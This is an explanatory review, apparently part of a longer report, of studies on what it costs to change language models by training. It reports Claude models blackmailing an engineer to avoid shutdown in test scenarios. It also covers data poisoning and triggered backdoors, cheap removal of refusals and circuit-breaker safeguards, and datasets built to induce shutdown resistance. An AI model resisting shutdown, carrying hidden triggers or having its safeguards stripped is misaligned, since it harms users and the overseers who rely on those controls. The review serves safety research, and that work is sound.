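By 2026 researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, most of them built by hand or found by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search. They picked eight target behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm, and looked for datasets that resembled ordinary training data but would cause one of these behaviors. In one of their methods, a language model wrote a description of a dataset, and a second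 step turned it into about 150 questions and answers. The software fine-tuned a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on these, measured the target behavior, and made small changes to the most successful descriptions before trying again.

The search produced 6,575 datasets, many of which also worked on larger models and on models from other developers. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 datasets and tried to predict a behavior that each would cause. They were right in only 63% of trials, where guessing would score 50%, while a leading language model was right in 86%.

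These results show that about 150 innocent-looking examples can shift a model's disposition, but the threshold for counting a shift was low. A dataset qualified if it raised the rate of the behavior above the original model's margin of error and at least three test answers showed the behavior. The datasets were also selected from thousands of candidates, each of which had to be trained on and tested, so deliberately finding such a dataset is much more expensive than using one.

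A developer can also install a new disposition by accident, at no extra cost. Ye and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model that Anthropic trained on a set of business-skills data. After release, it emerged that this data had made the model less honest.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Someone who can't run a model's training can still try to change the model by planting documents where its developer will collect them, a tactic called data poisoning. Until 2025, studies of poisoning during pretraining usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to plant more documents.

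Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents did not reliably install the backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every model size.

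The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model. They made up only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text. If the attack had required a constant share of 0.0035%, it would have taken about 5,400 poisoned documents for the larger model and 750,000 for a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was. If a constant number is enough, 250 would still work for a model like Qwen3, although nobody has tested this at such a scale.

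Dilution may matter so little because the clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them gives the model no direct evidence about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution that does occur.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests only when they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed the change.

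Producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviors a backdoor could trigger. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, said in its summary that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

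The backdoors were not very durable either. Further training on clean text gradually weakened them, and those the team installed in pretraining did not survive post-training. But the backdoors that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic installed by fine-tuning in 2024 persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

### Style without substance

It is harder to tell whether a model has learned to check its own work than whether it produces gibberish, because the model can appear to have changed when it hasn't. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to teach small models to verify their answers, admit uncertainty and respond to correction. The first experiment trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,085 examples that larger models had written to display these habits.

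Sadasivan found that two apparent gains from the training came from how the models were tested. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had risen from 14.6% to 29.9%, and its score for handling uncertainty had risen by 34 points. But the HumanEval test had cut off answers at 512 tokens, which hurt the original model more than the trained one. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original scored 36% and the trained model 28%. The gain in handling uncertainty disappeared when the same judge scored both models under the same instructions.

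The model learned the style of careful reasoning, such as writing that it was reconsidering an answer. But when told that its first answer was wrong, it gave a correct one only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training.

A larger Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse. Its score on a coding evaluation fell from 83.5% to 67.7%, partly because training on answers that were 89% essays had led it to answer programming questions with essays about code. Sadasivan avoided that problem in a third experiment, on French cooking, by using training answers that contained the right facts. Google's Gemma 4 E2B still covered fewer of the facts on a checklist after training, 38% compared with 45% before. Sadasivan's explanation is that training reinforced the style most because it was the same in every example, while the facts differed.

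All of these models had at most about 2.3 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. A small model may be unable to find its own mistakes, in which case no amount of training on the manner of self-correction would give it that ability. The experiments show that the small amount of fine-tuning that can install other dispositions isn't enough for one that depends on an ability the model lacks, and that a careless test can hide the failure. They don't show that dispositions in general take many examples or much money to install.

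### Reasons and stories

Large models can also learn a behavior too narrowly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would correct this.

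Researchers first generated scenarios much like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehavior on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the model's values and its reasons for acting well, the rate fell to 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

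Even so, success on scenarios that resembled the tests did not carry over well to other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training data, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like the tests.

Fine-tuning on three million tokens of ethical advice reduced misbehavior on the tests as much as fine-tuning on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a separate audit of its behavior. The advice data looked less relevant to the tests because it consists of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and the model is never given a reason to misbehave itself.

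The quality of the smaller dataset came from extra work on each answer, so its cost depended on more than its size. Claude wrote a draft and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Training on a dataset of similar size, built from the same kind of dilemmas but without the revision, lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 19%. With the revision, the rate fell to about 1%.

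Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed the constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on how AIs behave in its pretraining data, which includes a good deal of science fiction, and that the new stories changed this default.

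De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether reasons help with a much simpler behavior, putting the final answer in a box. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems with boxed answers. On questions outside math, it boxed only 10% of its answers. When each training answer also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to almost 95%.

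Stating the rule may not be the whole explanation. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the sentence with one unrelated to boxes, and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers outside math. They can't explain why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, and only the stated rule made the model box nearly all of its answers.

### What later training erases

Developers usually train a model more than once, so a disposition also has to survive later training. De la Fuente and Conmy examined this with two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had released. Both had been trained on about 10,000 answers, written by Claude, that apply a philosophy of impermanence, to make the model less inclined to protect itself at other people's expense. In two test scenarios, the original model misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and the version trained only on these answers did so about 10% of the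 time.

De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the version trained only on the answers had lost 88% of its improvement. The version that had first gone through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on documents about the same philosophy lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact numbers.

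The timing of ordinary training data mattered. Installing the philosophy had reduced the model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from about 70% to below 50%. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in about 3,000 of the model's own answers to ordinary questions from the start. The model then scored 69% and misbehaved in only 4% of tests. In a separate run, they added ordinary answers after the philosophy training. The GPQA score recovered just as well, but the rate of misbehavior rose to 41%, about where it had been before any training.

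The effects of training on documents may not last through further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. After both models were trained on 5,000 unrelated examples, the first model's advantage disappeared. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens as the questions and answers.

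More encouragingly, Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their documents and advice data persisted through reinforcement learning. However, models that had received neither also became better behaved during that stage, so reinforcement learning was reinforcing the earlier training. That made it an easier test than training for an unrelated goal would have been. AI agents at Anthropic later found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, but Anthropic noted that it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

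Good and bad dispositions are both fragile in this way. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, and it also repaired the misaligned models that Askin and colleagues had created. A developer can therefore remove an unwanted disposition cheaply if someone notices it, but can't assume that a desirable one will remain after a customer fine-tunes the model.

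### Three prices for a new disposition

A few hundred examples are often enough to change a model's behavior visibly, and for a model with around 8 billion parameters the training costs between a few cents and a few dollars. Most reported example counts refer to this kind of visible change, because researchers usually measure the effect straight after training. Visible changes include over-refusal and self-correction in name only, as well as the change the trainer wanted.

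A change that generalizes as intended doesn't necessarily need much more computation. Kutasov and colleagues used three million tokens of advice, only four times the data in the 7.5-cent example job, and one pass over them would cost about 30 cents on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the expense comes from deciding what the examples should contain, revising them, and testing the model in situations unlike its training. Falling chip prices reduce only part of this expense. Someone who copies a published approach still needs the tests to know whether it has worked on their own model.

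The cost of a lasting change depends on what happens to the model afterwards. Midtraining and mixing ordinary answers into the training data raise the initial cost, but the model then loses the new disposition more slowly. The owner must still test for the disposition after every later round of training, and sometimes pay to install it again.

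## What it costs to teach a model something it does not know

The cheap changes described so far mostly altered how a model used knowledge it already had. Testing whether missing knowledge costs more to supply requires models of the same size that fail the same questions for different reasons, some because a safeguard stops them from answering and others because they never learned the answers. Pretraining such models from scratch is expensive, but one team has done it.

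### Models that never learned a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software first filtered out material on one hazardous area of science by removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist words. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. A milder one used a small classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged.

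After pretraining, the team also gave copies of the ordinary model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when the subject comes up. These copies had learned about the subject during pretraining, and the safeguard only obstructed their use of that knowledge.

The test measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, through harmless multiple-choice questions. The ordinary model answered 43% correctly and the filtered models 34% to 35%; guessing would score 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the ordinary model scored 36% and the filtered models 24% to 27%, which is about chance. Filtering hardly affected the models' general ability.

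The team checked whether the form of the test explained the low scores. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also trained an ordinary model and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice items, with the hazardous subject removed. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them remained, which suggests that the filtered model really lacked the knowledge.

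The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on more than 24,000 scientific papers about the subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few dozen steps of such training, and the better ones within several hundred. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the longest attack tested. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

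### What 10,000 steps cost

Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens, over 10,000 steps, takes about nine hours on one H100 according to the 6ND rule, and costs $26 at $3 an hour. A hundred steps of the same size, enough to undo many earlier safeguards, would cost 26 cents. Filtering therefore made an attack much more expensive, but $26 of chip time would not deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

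The team expects the data to be the main obstacle. The team had a ready-made collection of relevant papers, and the collection's creators had spent over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would have to find or write it, perhaps with expert help. But any capable model can write the examples that remove refusals, since those examples only have to show compliance.

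The defender's costs were much higher. Pretraining one model took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about $47,000 at the same rate. The team estimates that filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, but the filtering run occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, about 18% of the chip time needed to train one model. A developer already planning to pretrain a model would pay extra only for the filtering.

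A serious limit of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Someone who can find the information with a search engine may therefore not need to teach it to the model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defenses held up when the model was fine-tuned and also given a passage in the prompt.

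Filtering also does little to prevent unwanted dispositions. In their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards against knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not against toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts found in few documents to explain a scientific procedure, but can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact. If they are right, this also explains why it costs more to teach a model new knowledge by fine-tuning than to change its disposition.

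All this evidence comes from models of one size, tested mostly with multiple-choice questions on one subject. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might learn more from 300 million tokens.

### Memorizing separate facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns harmless facts, which can be counted. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions about people, places and creative works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers to each. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

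The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat known ones. When its accuracy on other questions peaked, after five to ten passes over the data, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It eventually memorized everything within 50 passes, but by then it was making more mistakes about things it had known before. A simple formula describes its accuracy on a separate test:

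accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Suppose half the facts in a training set are ones the model already knows and half are new to it. A model that has learned to answer only the known half scores about 40.6%. Once it has learned the new half too, it scores 36.4%.

The damage was worst when every training example contained a fact the model didn't know. Its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% after a few passes through the data to 55.8% after 50. The training also did almost nothing for unknown facts outside the dataset, and the model answered only 3.2% of those questions correctly. A model has to learn unrelated facts one at a time, because learning where one person was born doesn't help it work out where someone else was born. A disposition, however, can spread from a few examples to many situations. Qi and colleagues used ten examples to change GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers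 to 11 kinds of harmful requests.

Later work has found ways to limit the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. When they added self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the answers of an earlier copy of itself, accuracy fell by only about two points and the model learned almost as many new facts.

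Kaplan and colleagues also investigated why the forgetting happens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a clue from earlier work, in which newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kaplan and colleagues taught models facts about invented places. The models began to make mistakes about cities such as Milan when the invented names resembled those of real cities. With random strings of characters as names, they forgot almost nothing even after a million new facts, so running out of room can't be the main cause. New facts seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

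Training a model to memorize 8,000 facts would cost about 45 cents at late-2026 prices, assuming 30 tokens per question and 50 passes over all 16,000 questions. That is about the same as the cost of removing a model's refusals. However, the 95% refers to the same questions the model trained on. A model may recite an answer and still be unable to use the fact when someone asks about it differently.

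### How many times a model must meet a fact

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much usable knowledge a model can hold. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people, trained small models on them from scratch, and calculated how many bits of information the models had stored. A birth date chosen at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years is one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits.

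The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after they were trained on each fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold a billion such birth dates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that later estimates put the capacity of language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

Filling a model to capacity takes 1,000 exposures to each fact, but a model with room to spare can learn a fact from fewer, even though researchers often quote these results as showing that a fact needs hundreds or thousands. The results also come from models pretrained on little besides the facts. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Marking the useful passages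 with a special token reduced the loss from 95% to about half.

Based on this figure, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a thousand 20-token sentences that all state one fact would take roughly 2.4 seconds of chip time and cost about a fifth of a cent. A million facts would cost about $2,000 if each needed its own sentences. The cost of adding knowledge therefore depends heavily on how many facts are added, whereas the cost of removing refusals doesn't depend on how many kinds of request the model will then answer.

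### From a small library to all of Wikipedia

Real documents rarely state a fact a thousand times. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Meta's Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. After training on the texts themselves, the model answered questions about them less accurately than before, perhaps because it had seen each fact in only one form and had lost some of its general command of English.

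The team therefore had GPT-4 Turbo expand the collection. For each text, it listed the people, places and ideas mentioned, then wrote new passages about how two or three of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token of the original. After training on this text twice, the model answered 56.2% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the original texts, up from 39.5%. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the synthetic text doubled, so each further point required more added text than the last. Training on simple paraphrases helped much less.

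The two passes would cost about $91 in chip time, excluding some general text that the team mixed in. Generating the 455 million tokens of data would have cost far more, $13,650 at GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 list price of $30 per million output tokens, before any charge for reading the original texts. The price has since fallen sharply. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produced a dataset of the same size from the same texts with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which hosting companies offer for less than $1 per million tokens.

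Tang and colleagues also simplified the method to seven fixed instructions, such as asking for a case study or a teacher's explanation of a passage, and matched or beat more elaborate systems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on rewrites of 200 short encyclopedia passages. It answered 58.2% of questions correctly with five rewrites of each passage, and 70.7% with 27. If those rewrites were as long as the ones in the team's largest dataset, 27 for each passage came to only about a million tokens in total, and training on them once would cost ten cents. So adding a small body of knowledge can be nearly as cheap as adding a new disposition. The team went on to use 3,200 rewrites per passage, or 4,000 tokens for each original token, to get the highest score they could.

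The cost rises with the amount of material to be taught. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document and then carry them out. They used the resulting text to teach Llama 3.1 8B obscure facts from a selection of Wikipedia articles. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 66% after 20,000 steps on a dataset of about 4 billion words, while training repeatedly on the original articles raised it to only 16%. One pass over the dataset would cost about $530. The articles were almost certainly in Llama's pretraining data, so some of the gain may have come from strengthening knowledge it already had instead of adding new facts.

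As the researchers added more articles, the model recalled each one less well. They corrected this by changing the weights more at each step and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text, which made the training more like pretraining. A version that covered all of Wikipedia used a trillion generated tokens, and the chip time alone would cost about $100,000. That 8-billion-parameter model answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 405B, a model fifty times its size.

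Since 2024, researchers have learned to add facts with less forgetting and much cheaper training text, but they still need many versions of each document. It is often simpler to let the model look things up. On the questions about the 265 texts, Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% without training on them when a search tool supplied relevant passages, compared with the 56.2% Yang, Band and colleagues achieved by training. Giving the model the right document without training it matched Lin and colleagues' best training on obscure Wikipedia facts and did much better on questions about company accounts, with 44% correct compared with 27%.

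### Adding skill

Skills are harder to count than facts, and looking something up can't always replace a skill. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* tested how much skill further training could add to gpt-oss. The researchers first used RL to remove the model's refusals, which did not reduce its general ability. They then ran more RL on biology problems, with a web browser available, and separately on 264 hacking exercises from public competitions.

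In cybersecurity the training achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where it had to chain many steps together, it failed every time unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several attempts at each step added at most four points. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model's original training had already covered general skills like time management, tool use and persistence at length.

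Many biology scores rose substantially, but mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could search the web. On one set of questions, the retrained model did better than human experts. The released model had scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer, so the improvement is almost no evidence of learning. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

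OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. This made no clear difference when the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filters were meant to remove every relevant document, because a model trained on 500 mentions of a fact instead of 1,000 may well still learn it.

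OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on chip time, but the cost of this experiment is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI did not report how many examples or steps it used. The small gain in cybersecurity doesn't prove that fine-tuning can't teach the skill. The training set was small, and OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL, so it had probably obtained the easy improvements before the experiment began.

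DeepSeek succeeded with a large RL run. Its September 2025 paper in *Nature* reports that training the R1 reasoning model took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the base model, which cost about $5.6 million. In the main RL experiment, accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because the base model could already solve some of the problems, RL may have made an existing ability reliable as well as adding to it.

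### The costs side by side

Dollar figures are estimates of the cost of chip time at $3 an hour, unless marked otherwise in the table. They leave out the cost of making the data.

| Change | Study | Amount of training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qi and colleagues | 10 examples, at most 25,000 tokens | Under $0.20 (OpenAI's charge) |
| Remove refusals from Llama 3 8B | Volkov | 5 minutes on one GPU | Under $0.50 (reported) |
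| Undo a safeguard added after pretraining, 6.9 billion parameters | O'Brien and colleagues | Dozens to hundreds of steps; 100 steps is about 3 million tokens | $0.26 for 100 steps |
| Try to restore a subject filtered out of pretraining, 6.9 billion parameters | O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | $26 |
| Teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 texts | Yang, Band and colleagues | 910 million tokens | $91 |
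| Teach Llama 3.1 8B obscure facts from Wikipedia | Lin and colleagues | 20,000 steps on a dataset of about 5 billion tokens | $530 per pass |
| Teach an 8-billion-parameter model all of Wikipedia | Lin and colleagues | 1 trillion tokens | $100,000 |
| Train DeepSeek's base model to reason | DeepSeek | 147,000 GPU-hours | $294,000 (reported) |

The 25,000 tokens in the top row are what $0.20 bought at OpenAI's 2023 training price of $8 per million.

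The fairest comparison is between the two rows from *Deep Ignorance*, because the models are the same size and face the same questions. But the count of dozens to hundreds of steps comes partly from earlier studies that used different models and processed different amounts of text per step. The two Llama 3 8B rows are also reasonably comparable. Teaching the model 265 texts cost about 180 times as much as removing its refusals, and the teaching was far from complete, since the model scored 56% on a test where guessing scores 25%.

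The remaining rows differ in more than price. Removing refusals changes one behavior, while teaching a model Wikipedia adds millions of separate facts, so dividing the cost by the number of facts would make knowledge look cheaper. Researchers removing refusals also usually wanted the cheapest run that worked, whereas Lin and colleagues and Tang and colleagues kept adding data to see how far accuracy would rise. The price of R1's RL reflects the model's size, 671 billion parameters, as well as the difficulty of the skill.

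## Small training sets that raised test scores

In some experiments, training on a thousand examples, and in one case on a single example, sharply raised a model's scores on mathematics tests. The training usually cost tens of dollars or less. Because mathematics scores measure what a model can do, these runs appear to have added a capability for about what it costs to change a disposition. They are the strongest evidence against the rule suggested by the comparisons so far, that adding capabilities is expensive while changing dispositions is cheap.

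### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them picked from online forums and how-to guides. People judged the resulting model's answers to 300 new prompts equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Fifteen passes over the 750,000 tokens of training data would cost about $9 at late-2026 prices.

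Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their evidence was people's preferences among answers, which reflect something closer to a disposition than a skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on LIMA's examples with training on the same number of examples of a single task, such as math word problems. A Llama 3 8B model trained on the task did far better at it than one trained on LIMA's examples, so learning an assistant's style had not brought out all of the model's mathematical ability.

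Two papers in early 2025 used small datasets to improve reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions, mainly in mathematics, with long worked reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. The fine-tuned model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, was 50.0%, up from 26.7% before fine-tuning. Training took seven GPU-hours, or $21 at $3 an hour. The score reached 56.7% when software added the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning to keep it from finishing too early. The test has 30 problems, so the three scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers.

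Choosing the examples took more work than training on them. The team collected 59,029 questions, had Gemini answer them all, and filtered the results for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool raised the score to only 36.7%. Training on the whole pool raised it to 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000, but took 394 GPU-hours and cost about $1,180. An automatic grader judged only 54% of the selected answers correct, so the model seems to have learned a way of working through a problem.

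Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems filtered from tens of millions, which raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting score differs from the one in *s1* at least partly because *LIMO* averaged over 16 answers to each problem and *s1* used one. One pass over the 817 examples would cost at most $6. Training the model on 100,000 examples from a public collection instead lowered its score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

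### One mathematics problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its final answer matched the stored answer. Training on the best single problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost identical results.

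Training on another problem, which was to find the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. The model can't have learned much mathematics from this problem. Before training, the model already gave the correct answer to one decimal place, 12.7, in 58% of attempts, and scores on other problems rose even though the training rewarded a slightly wrong stored answer, 12.8.

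Much of the gain came from putting answers in the required form. When the researchers rewarded the model for doing this, whether or not the answer was right, its MATH500 score rose to about 65%, which accounts for 29 of the 38 points. Before training, up to 40% of the model's responses on this test ended in repetition, which can keep it from giving a final answer. Putting the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 59%. A 7-billion-parameter version rose from 51.0% to 75.4% with the worked solution in its prompt and to 79.2% with RL. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rarely repeated itself, training on the sail problem added only five points.

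The researchers note that using one example saves no computation. The model wrote 1,024 answers at every step, or about two million over 2,000 steps. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the weight updates would cost about $38, and generating the answers would add to that. Most of the improvement from the sail problem came in the first 100 steps, for which the weight updates would cost about $2 on the same assumptions. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports a total cost of $9 for training and testing a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA in a different RL experiment. That model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME.

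In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. A mathematics problem contains no biology, so the training must have helped the model use what it already knew.

### Thirteen parameters

The size of an update more directly limits what training could have added. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about three million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed random patterns of weight changes in advance and trained only the strength of each pattern, so each trained number changes weights throughout the network.

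Training 13 such numbers with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a collection of simple word problems, from 76% to 91%. In another comparison in the same paper, the starting score is 88.2%, which would leave a gain of less than four points. Results on harder material are more informative. The model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights trained. Training the 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

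The 13 trained numbers, at two bytes each, hold 208 bits, as much as 13 of the random birth dates that Allen-Zhu and Li had their models memorize. That is far too little to store methods for solving mathematics problems, so nearly all the skill must have been in the frozen weights. Some of that skill may have been familiarity with the tests. Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

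Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues think this is because it trains the model to imitate every token of an answer, including irrelevant wording, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on success. Reinforcement learning still requires paying to generate answers, however few parameters are trained. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems and about 90,000 sampled answers. At 300 tokens each, training on those answers would cost up to about $3, plus the cost of generating them.

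The costs in the table are estimates at $3 per H100-hour and exclude the work of making the data.

| Study | Model | Examples | Test | Before | After | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | LLaMA 65B | 1,000 | Human comparison with GPT-4 | – | Equal or better in 43% of cases | $9 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | $21 |
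| Ye, Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% | Up to $6 per pass |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | MATH500 | 36.0% | 73.6% | About $38, plus generation |
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 13 trained numbers | 7,500 | GSM8K | 76% | 91% | Up to $3, plus generation |

### What pretraining had already paid for

The usual explanation for these results is that fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. On this view, the $21 paid for only the last step of a much more expensive process. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that would cost around $7 million for the 32-billion-parameter model.

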